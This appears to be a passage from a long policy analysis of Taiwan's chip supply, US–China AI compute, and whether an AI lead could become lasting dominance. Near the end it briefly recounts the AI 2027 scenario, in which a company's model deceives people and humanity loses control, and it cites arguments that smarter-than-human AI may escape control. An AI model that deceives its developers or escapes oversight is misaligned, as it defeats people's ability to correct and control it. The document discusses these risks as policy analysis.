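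Dies made in Arizona would still have to be packaged. TSMC signed a ten-year agreement in June with the American company Amkor to expand packaging there (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Intel can also do advanced packaging, but Nvidia would probably have to redesign its packages to suit Intel's methods. So for a year or more, Arizona might produce many dies that nobody could package into finished chips.

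Intel and Samsung both have 2 nm processes but could not quickly replace much of TSMC's output. A design made for TSMC doesn't work in their factories, because the transistors, layouts and chemicals differ. Ben Thompson's *TSMC Risk*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, says that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years.

Few customers have started that work. Mickle reports in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* that the US government cut its grants to Samsung and Intel by $2.3 billion because they hadn't found buyers for what their planned American factories would make. Samsung has since won an order from Tesla for its Texas factory. Nvidia has invested $5 billion in Intel, and Apple has been evaluating Intel's manufacturing.

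AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Leans Into Artificial Intelligence Chips* (2025) cites a 2025 TrendForce projection that the United States would make about 22% of the world's advanced logic chips by 2030, twice its share in 2021. Mickle puts the American share of all chips in 2030 at only 10%, but that figure is compatible with TrendForce's because it includes memory and simple chips. If AI still needed only 12% of advanced logic chips, a 22% share would be enough to make every American AI chip at home. But AI's share is growing fast, so 22% probably won't be enough.

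### The first weeks and the following years

If all chipmaking and packaging in Taiwan stopped on 1 January 2027, data centres elsewhere would be barely affected at first, because servers already on their way would keep arriving. Nvidia makes about 1.9 million H100-equivalents a month, so even one month's output in transit would match all the compute in China at the end of 2025.

A wafer spends about three months in TSMC's factories, so if production stopped, unfinished chips equivalent to nearly 6 million H100s would be stuck in Taiwan. A long power cut or an attack would probably ruin them.

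Next, companies would use up their stocks of chips. According to Mickle, a confidential 2022 report by the consultancy McKinsey for the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months. AI companies may have less in reserve now, because they install scarce chips as soon as they get them.

Existing data centres could run for years. Some chips would fail, and operators would repair servers with parts from broken ones. They might run out of cheaper components first, such as network and power-control chips, many of which are also made in Taiwan. Taiwanese companies also build more than 90% of AI servers, according to Domino Theory, though Foxconn and Wistron have assembly plants in Texas.

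Replacing the lost factories would take longest. Thompson quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying a new one takes two to three years. TSMC finished the structure of its second Arizona factory in 2025 but expects volume production only in late 2027. Once the machines are in place, preparing the production lines can take up to a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025).

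Emergency spending could shorten construction, but ASML's output would still limit the pace. If half of the 314 EUV machines now in operation are in Taiwan, which is a guess, replacing them would take ASML's entire output for about two years at 80 machines a year. TSMC would also need its engineers, many of whom might be unable to leave Taiwan in a war. Its Arizona site has relied heavily on staff flown in from Taiwan.

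### Would China catch up?

A simple model shows roughly how a halt would affect American and Chinese compute. At the end of 2026, the United States might have 30 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as a year earlier, and mainland China about 3.5 million. The Chinese figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the United States would surely cut off in a war. Suppose that 5% of all chips fail each year, American companies get no new ones, and Chinese factories add 1 million H100-equivalents a year, close to Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2028.

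| Years after the stoppage | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 3.5 million | 8.6 times |
| 1 | 28.5 million | 4.3 million | 6.6 times |
| 3 | 25.7 million | 5.9 million | 4.4 times |
| 5 | 23.2 million | 7.2 million | 3.2 times |

If Taiwan's chip production stopped, the United States' lead over China in AI computing power would halve in about three years, though the United States would keep most of its advantage in installed chips. Without the stoppage, the United States would continue to have about nine times as much computing power as China if it added 15 million H100-equivalents a year and China added 1.7 million, including smuggled chips.

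Assuming five years without any new American chips is too pessimistic. Replacing the chips that fail would at first take only 1.5 million new chips a year, a fifth of what the first Arizona factory could supply once someone could package its dies.

The assumption about China could be wrong in either direction. If the allies responded to an attack by withholding parts and chemicals, SMIC's production could also collapse, and the American lead would hardly shrink. But South Korean companies would have HBM that they couldn't sell to Nvidia, and smugglers would have plenty to offer Huawei, which needs this memory more than anything else.

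A stoppage would also change how much time a compute lead is worth. While the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year and methods become three times as efficient, a lead of 8.6 times is worth about 10 months. If the supply of chips dries up, training compute eventually stops growing and only the better methods remain:

lag in years = ln(4.4) / ln(3) = 1.35, or about 16 months

So after three years the American lead would be half as large in compute but perhaps longer in time, because AI would be advancing more slowly everywhere. This estimate is rough. China's growing stock of chips would shorten the lead time a little, and copying American models could shorten it a lot, while running fewer experiments would lengthen it by slowing the search for better methods. Still, destroying Taiwan's factories looks like a poor way for China to catch up.

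### Earthquake, sabotage, blockade and invasion

Only severe damage would cause a stoppage as long as the one in the model. Earthquakes have so far done much less damage than that. After a strong one in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours. TSMC could lose weeks or months of production after a worse earthquake near Hsinchu, where it has its headquarters and research centre, but it also has large factories further south, and foreign suppliers could send help at once.

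A shutdown caused by sabotage could be similarly brief. In 2018 a computer virus stopped many of TSMC's machines for about three days. Domino Theory suggests that hackers using AI could disrupt production without an open attack, which would let China slow the American build-up while denying responsibility. Physical damage to EUV machines from sabotage would take much longer to repair.

A blockade would leave the factories intact but cut off what they need. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, so the government might soon have to choose between supplying energy to factories and to homes. If flights continued, TSMC could still export finished chips by air, since they weigh very little. How long the disruption lasted would depend on whether other countries broke the blockade. In one scenario in the German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks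 Taiwan*, China tries to quarantine Taiwan's main ports, and American warships escort merchant vessels through without incident.

The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a blockade meant to give China control of TSMC. After the crisis has more than halved the company's value, China offers to buy 51% of it and promises to protect Taiwan's sea and air traffic if Taipei accepts. A sale would be worse for the United States than a stoppage because Beijing would control a working chokepoint. China would still depend on foreign machines and parts, so the allies could make the purchase far less valuable.

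An invasion would probably stop production for years. Eyck Freymann, a China scholar interviewed in *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage* (2026), expects fighting or deliberate sabotage to destroy the factories before China could capture them. Even intact factories would need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and thousands of engineers, many of whom would not stay. China could also destroy the factories with missiles, without landing troops.

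### Published cost estimates

Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that a war between China and the United States over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output (Insurance Journal, 2026). Taiwan would lose 40% of its output, South Korea 23%, China 11% and the United States 6.6%, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. Bloomberg estimated in 2024 that a blockade alone would cost $5 trillion, or 5% of global output (MUFG, *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait*, 2024).

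The SIA's confidential report covered only a complete cutoff of chips from Taiwan. It estimated that output would fall by 11% in the United States ($2.5 trillion) and 16% in China ($2.8 trillion). Its estimate of the US loss from the cutoff alone was higher than Bloomberg's estimate of the US loss from an entire war.

The estimates probably make different assumptions about how much other production would stop without chips. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, which carries Bloomberg's 2024 analysis, puts industries that use chips directly at 5.6% of the world economy, so a loss of 11% would require the damage to spread well beyond them. The SIA's members also had a reason to welcome a high estimate of the losses, because they stood to receive subsidies that Congress was then considering.

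### Does dependence on Taiwan's chips prevent a war?

The journalist Craig Addison coined the term "silicon shield" in 2000. According to Domino Theory, he argued that the United States, Japan and Europe would not let China cut off Taiwan's exports of computer hardware. Others add that China needs the chips itself and would hurt its own economy by attacking. The SIA's and Bloomberg's 2026 figures support this second argument, since in both China would lose a larger share of its output than the United States.

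Thompson thinks export controls have weakened this protection. *TSMC Risk* and the earlier Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* make the argument in three steps:

1. The controls stop Chinese companies from getting their best chips from TSMC, so China has less to lose if its factories are destroyed.
2. American AI companies depend on TSMC more than ever, so the United States has more to lose.
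3. If only the United States were about to gain AI that gave it a decisive military advantage, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC first.

Thompson would therefore let Huawei order chips from TSMC and let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips, while tightening the ban on selling chipmaking machines to China. China would then depend on Taiwan again. The US would give up most of its compute lead to make war less likely.

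The first step is only partly right, because although China has lost access to TSMC's most advanced AI chips, its electronics industry still buys huge numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan, and a war would also disrupt its trade and finance. Beijing also seems unlikely to accept renewed dependence, since it let in few H200s when Washington offered them.

The third step is more worrying, but it depends on timing. Destroying TSMC would not remove the chips already in American data centres. If those chips were enough to build AI that gives a decisive advantage, the attack would come too late. If progress were slow, China would do better to wait for its own chip industry to improve. The incentive to attack is strongest between these two cases, when Chinese leaders believe that a few more years of Taiwanese chips would make the American lead permanent.

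Chips may also make Taiwan a target. In May 2022, before the main export controls, the Chinese economist Chen Wenling publicly argued that Beijing should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions. Freymann's view that the shield is one part of deterrence and can't replace the rest seems the most sensible. Nobody can measure how much it adds, because Chinese leaders also weigh military risks and Taiwan's political meaning.

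### Does moving factories to America leave Taiwan exposed?

Taiwan tries to keep its most valuable work at home. Mickle reports that the government unofficially requires TSMC to introduce its newest technology on the island first. TSMC started making 3 nm chips in Taiwan in 2022 and plans to start making them in Arizona in late 2027. Its main research centre is also in Taiwan, and foreign factories would struggle to develop new processes without it.

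Washington has used tariffs to move more production. In April 2025 President Trump announced a 32% tariff on Taiwanese goods, though it excluded chips. Commerce Secretary Lutnick later told American chip executives to buy half their chips from American factories or pay a 100% tariff. An agreement followed on 15 January 2026:

- Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit guarantees.
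- The United States capped tariffs on Taiwanese goods at 15% and exempted chip companies from some tariffs if they planned to produce there.
- The Commerce Department set a goal of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States.

In July TSMC raised its planned American investment from $165 billion to $265 billion, enough for 12 factories and packaging plants, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). But 13 of the 25 plants it is building worldwide this year are in Taiwan, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026).

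Many Taiwanese dislike the shift of chip production abroad. In polls cited by Domino Theory, a majority said it weakened the silicon shield, and over 80% attributed TSMC's American investments to pressure from Washington. The magazine fears that a stoppage could become tolerable for the United States, which might tempt Beijing to test whether Washington would still fight.

The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* takes the opposite view, that joint investment could strengthen the shield by tying American interests more closely to Taiwan's. Taiwan's leaders increasingly play down the role of chips. President Lai Ching-te says that America supported Taiwan before its chip industry became important, and Deputy Foreign Minister Chen Ming-chi has said, "I'm not a true believer in the silicon shield."

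The fear looks premature for this decade. Even with 22% of advanced logic production in 2030, the United States would still need Taiwan for most of its phone and computer chips, and the war costs above would fall only modestly. AI could be an exception, because it needs a small share of the wafers and governments could give it priority. The United States might therefore be able to supply its AI industry without Taiwan several years before it could supply the rest of its economy.

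## Could a temporary lead become permanent?

A lead in chips fades once the follower can get as many new chips as the leader, because the leader's old ones wear out. Suppose chips last five years, and the United States adds 25 units of computing power a year while China adds 1. The United States then has a steady stock of 125 units and China has 5. If China's supply jumps to 25 units a year, its stock catches up within five years:

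| Years after the jump | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 5 | 25 times |
| 1 | 125 | 29 | 4.3 times |
| 3 | 125 | 77 | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 125 | 125 | None |

In reality China's supply would rise over several years, so catching up would take longer. But world chip output is also growing, which makes old stocks matter less. If both countries' annual supply were doubling every year, and China's then jumped from a twenty-fifth of the American level to the same level, the American lead in total chips would fall below a factor of two within a year.

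If both countries use equally good methods, a 25-fold lead in compute puts China about 16 months behind, according to the formula used earlier for the gap between models. China would be 7 months behind one year after the jump and only 2 months behind after three years.

Chips can lead to permanent dominance only if the United States uses its years of advantage to gain something that lasts. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition, which is a technological and general superiority large enough for "complete world domination". Lasting dominance requires less, because a country can be dominant without ruling the world.

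Bostrom argued that the outcome depends on how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes weeks, a project with a lead of a few months will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time.

### When AI does the research

Most arguments for a permanent lead rely on AI that improves AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that vast numbers of automated researchers could fit a decade of progress in AI methods into a year or less. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also calls a tenfold speedup plausible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, connected the idea to chips in a January 2025 essay defending export controls. He thought that if China could not get millions of chips, the United States and its allies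 might be the only ones with the best AI for a while, and might turn this temporary lead into a durable one.

Automating research would make a chip lead more valuable, because chips would supply the researchers as well as run the experiments. A simple model treats research output as the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. If two countries have equal human research workforces and one has ten times the compute, that country produces √10, or about 3.2, times as much research. If AI does all the research, the country also has ten times the labour, so it produces ten times as much. China's large supply of talented engineers would then matter much less.

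The best evidence on how far automation has gone comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed employees about their work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

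Anthropic published its own measure in September. Its staff sorted about 15,000 research tasks into categories, and Claude rated how much of each kind of work AI was doing. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

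A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If only the methods improved faster, they had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better methods come from labour and experiments. With the square-root model and no extra compute, the boost to labour has to be the square of the speedup, or four to nine times.
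3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. This brings Cotra's guess to about ten times.

Anthropic's employees informally put the boost at about twelve times, which is close, though people are poor judges of their own productivity.

These estimates are much less certain than the exact figures suggest. METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's 26% figure also depends on Claude's judgement of its own role.

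AI is also better at some parts of research than others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of tasks models can complete, mostly in software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study is a large part of research, and training models to do this is hard because nobody can quickly check whether a choice was good.

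### How long a head start is enough?

Faster research doesn't by itself make a lead last longer. If the United States automates AI research and China does the same seven months later with equal resources, China will pass every later milestone seven months after the United States. However, the American systems' advantage in capability at any given moment will grow.

The lead needed is therefore the advantage that would be decisive, measured in years of ordinary progress, divided by the speedup. Nobody knows how large a decisive advantage is. Aschenbrenner's comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he put Iraq's military technology 20 to 30 years behind that of the American-led coalition. The table uses 20 years and a more generous threshold of 5:

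| Speedup | Lead needed to be 5 years ahead | Lead needed to be 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 3 times | 20 months | 6.7 years |
| 10 times | 6 months | 2 years |
| 30 times | 2 months | 8 months |

At the speed METR measured, today's gap of five to nine months between public models is far too short to meet either threshold. A tenfold speedup would make it long enough for the lower threshold, and a speedup of about thirtyfold would make it long enough for the higher one. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the speedup reaches about fiftyfold by autumn 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers METR's result several months ahead of that scenario.

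Whether the speedup can get that large depends on whether it feeds on itself. Suppose AI cuts the time needed for a year's worth of ordinary progress to six months, and each further year's worth takes 30% less time than the one before. If China starts the same process seven months after the United States, it begins about 1.2 years' worth behind. The gap grows to 2 after 13 months, counting from the American start, and to 5.8 after 19 months. If each year's worth went on taking six months, the gap would stay at 1.2. (With the 30% reductions, progress would become infinitely fast after 20 months, so something would have to slow it down before then.)

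Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings make the case for the first step much stronger than he had believed. The second step could still fail if compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck. Davidson now considers runaway acceleration more likely, but still uncertain. Without it, he expects full automation to speed up progress by only two to three times.

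So the feedback could turn a lead of months into a decisive one, but only if it compounds well beyond anything METR measured. Chip controls help the leader by delaying the follower and slowing its progress. But they can't do much for a leader that loses its advantage before research is largely automated.

### Growing faster than everyone else

A country could also become dominant by outgrowing its rivals economically. Countries' shares of world output stay the same if they all grow at the same constant rate. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, asks what would happen if growth sped up as an economy got bigger, because AI and robots could turn output into more workers. Its model makes the growth rate proportional to the size of the economy:

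Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k sets how fast growth accelerates. If k is 0.001 and two blocs start with 60 and 40 units of output, they grow at 6% and 4% a year at first. The larger bloc's share of their combined output rises from 60% to 69% after ten years, 86% after fifteen and 93% after sixteen.

This depends on the larger bloc not sharing its growth. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought therefore thinks a country would need more than half of world output first. The United States might reach that share by leading in AI. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce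 more than half.

Copying is the more serious obstacle. Followers can adopt an invention without repeating the work that produced it, which is how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. Forethought also points out that most factories and workers are outside the United States. German workers might use instructions from an American AI to build better robots, but those robots would be in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to forbid American companies from making some of their most profitable sales.

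Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It considers the most likely version to be an American-led alliance that extends today's chip controls in order to leave authoritarian countries behind. It notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth that much. If they are right, countries' shares of world output would hardly change, and the leader could not become dominant this way.

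Even a very large economic lead could be temporary, because the leader would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and other countries would then catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have an advantage that others could not overcome by copying its technology. This is the clearest published account of how a lead could become permanent, but it is also the most speculative, and it depends on technology that does not exist.

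### Turning better AI into military superiority

Aschenbrenner thought a one- or two-year lead in superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) could be as decisive in war as the coalition's technology was against Iraq in 1991. AI could find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, direct swarms of drones and design new weapons. Hacking is the quickest to use because it needs no new factories. Most other weapons still need testing and production, and China makes far more ships and drones than the United States.

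Nuclear weapons make superiority much harder to use. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had about 600 warheads. A defence that stopped 95% of them would let 30 through if China could launch them all. To dictate terms to China, the United States would need to be confident of destroying or disabling nearly every warhead, and it could not test the whole system beforehand. AI might make this possible, for example by tracking submarines, but it would be much harder than winning a conventional war.

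The United States has had a large military lead of this kind before. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with help from spies in the American programme. Some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to keep the monopoly. The US government instead proposed international control of atomic energy, which the Soviets rejected. The lead did not become permanent, partly because the United States was unwilling to do what was needed to keep it.

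### The entente

Preventing rivals from catching up is the most direct way to make a lead last. In the chip model, China's supply would simply never make the jump to 25 units a year. Amodei described a relatively peaceful version in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. He proposed an "entente", or alliance of democracies, that would work in stages:

1. The democracies secure the AI supply chain, build powerful AI quickly and deny their adversaries chips and chipmaking machines.
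2. They use AI to gain military superiority.
3. They share AI's benefits with countries that support the alliance.
4. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated and eventually do better by giving up the competition and accepting the same offer.

Amodei thought that even a temporary advantage might be enough to achieve the "eternal 1991" he hoped for, a lasting version of the period after the Soviet Union collapsed, when democracies had the upper hand. Anthropic made much the same case in its February 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit, calling for democracies to lead in AI and to govern the supply of chips.

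The entente's advantage over simple denial is that it gives China a reason to stop competing. But Beijing would have to trust the alliance to keep sharing once China could no longer compete. China's refusal of most of the H200s suggests it would not accept far deeper dependence unless it had already lost. The allies' objections to the MATCH Act suggest they would not follow Washington through all four stages without more say in the decisions.

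A harsher version would use AI to sabotage Chinese chip factories and data centres. This would need no one's agreement, but China would probably treat it as an act of war.

### Theft, open release and faster chipmaking

Stealing a model can erase a software lead in a day. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 2.8 terabytes, which would take a little over six hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the leading American company's model early in 2027, just as it is becoming useful for research.

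A country that steals a model still needs chips to run it. If China had a tenth of the American compute, it could run about a tenth as many copies and experiments. A lead in chips, unlike a lead in methods, therefore survives theft. This is one of the better arguments for chip controls if automated research is close.

Automation could also make theft rarer. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, responding to Forethought's article *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that once AI does the research, no human will know the important secrets, so spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the world with a head start of "Years definitely, months maybe", if nobody attacked or embargoed it. This seems too optimistic about security, because the model and the systems that control access to it would still be worth stealing.

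A company can also release a model for anyone to download, and it can't recall the copies afterward. An open model is most useful where there are chips to run it, so open release doesn't remove an American lead in compute. But it weakens the second half of dominance, the ability to get one's way, because a country that can run a good Chinese model has less to lose if Washington cuts it off.

Faster research could also cut several years from the time China needs to replace the chips and machines it cannot buy. The leader would have to turn its lead into a lasting advantage before China did so.

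### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that expects to lose everything may act before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think this risk already limits what any country can achieve. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

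In their account, a state that sees a rival close to AI dominance can escalate from spying on the project to secretly corrupting its training runs, hacking its power supply or cooling, and finally bombing its data centres. Because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, each side knows that the other could stop it, so neither tries for dominance. A secretive American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would therefore be more likely to provoke an attack than to succeed.

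MAIM is less reliable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear strike is obvious, but spies may not be able to tell an ordinary training run from a decisive one. In the compounding example above, the American advantage grows from 2 to 5.8 years' worth of progress in six months, so China would have to attack while the evidence was still weak and risk a war over a project that might have failed anyway. The leading country could also spread its chips over many sites or put them underground to make them harder to destroy.

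*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone plans for it, and that governments should make it more stable. Their warning is persuasive, because China could try sabotage without being certain of success. Their case that deterrence can be stable is less convincing, because two governments that misjudge each other's progress could end up in a war that neither wanted.

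Chip controls are still useful under a strategy of deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track AI chips closely so that terrorists and rogue states can't get them, and they want more American chip factories in case of a war over Taiwan. Neither aim requires permanent dominance over China.

### A lead as time for safety or bargaining

Many supporters of chip controls want a lead because of what they could do with the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies should slow down so that work on AI's risks can keep up. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also asks Washington in the essay to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. The two requests fit together because a bigger lead lets the leader slow down for longer without falling behind.

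*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Chinese developers did not wait too, three such delays would give them six to nine months to catch up, which is about the whole lead in public models. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) objects to the plan for this reason. But waiting would also delay the models that Chinese developers copy, so they would probably gain less than nine months.

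*AI 2027* shows how hard the choice could be. Its fictional American company finds signs that its best model is deceiving people, but China is only two months behind. In one ending, the company carries on and humanity loses control of AI. In the other, it slows down, makes a safer model and stays ahead because the government has combined the compute of several American companies.

If a country pauses for safety until its rival catches up, it no longer has a lead to turn into lasting dominance, though it has used the lead well if the pause prevented a disaster. Gaining a year for safety requires controls that hold for a few years, while dominance requires controls that hold until something makes the lead permanent.

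The United States could also use its lead to bargain, offering to relax chip controls if China accepted limits on dangerous AI projects and inspections to verify them. Such an offer is worth most while China is short of chips. Judging by the chip model, much of its value could disappear within a year or two of China catching up in production, so waiting to negotiate might weaken Washington's position. Beijing would also need to believe that the United States wanted limits for both sides, and Amodei's combination of a slowdown with tighter chip controls evidently did not persuade it.

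### Would a race for dominance make AI more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition affects safety. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety effort from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety effort wins, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety effort. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a rival that makes no safety effort can put almost 0.3 into safety and still win, which leaves about a 70% chance of disaster. If the lead is only 0.05, the chance is about 95%.

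In the model, a larger lead gives a careful leader more room for caution, which is an argument for chip controls. But the danger also grows with enmity, or how much each team minds the other winning. Controls meant to keep China permanently behind probably increase both the lead and the enmity, so they could raise or lower the danger overall. The effect also depends on whether the leader uses its room for caution. American companies compete with one another as well as with China, and a national lead of seven months does not help a company whose closest rival is also American.

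In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that nobody knows how to control AI that is smarter than people, so the country that builds it first will lose control of it first. He thinks the United States and China should both refuse to build it, for their own sakes, and develop more limited AI tools. If he is right about control, a lead in building such AI is worth nothing. Supporters of the entente can answer that China might build it anyway, and that a cautious leader has a better chance of making it safe. Tegmark's alternative would work only if both countries believed in the danger and could check on each other.

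*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) makes a related objection to Amodei. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh China's factories, energy and engineers, it is unclear why the United States should expect to stay in control of it. If AI is less powerful than that, those strengths still matter, and a small lead in models will not bring military domination. Some middle ground exists, since AI could be very useful in war and remain under its owners' control, but it is harder to assume that control will be easy when the claim about dominance is stronger.

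### Is one country's dominance worth wanting?

The best argument for American dominance rests on the assumption that AI will give some country overwhelming power. If so, many people would prefer that country to be a democracy, since voters and courts can limit what it does. A single leading country could also end the race and hold everyone to safety rules that rivals might never agree to.

The argument depends on American institutions surviving the power they gain. A critic in the magazine Current Affairs attacks the entente as a simple story of good democracies against bad autocracies, and points out that the power would go to whoever controls the American military. Amodei shares some of this worry. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he argued in a January 2026 essay that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't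 make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

A government needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse it. AI could weaken this check. Forethought suggests that a small group could stage a coup and then run the government and much of the economy with obedient AI. Such a group could also keep a lead over other countries more easily, because it could ban profitable exports without worrying about voters or companies. Lasting dominance is therefore most achievable in conditions that are among the worst for the people living under it.

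Dominance by an alliance would be harder to abuse, since several governments would have to agree. But Forethought points out that any group that wins by excluding others can later split in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal members can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Binding promises or a shared commitment to democracy might prevent this. Without either, a smaller ally such as the Netherlands would have good reason to keep its own control over ASML's machines.
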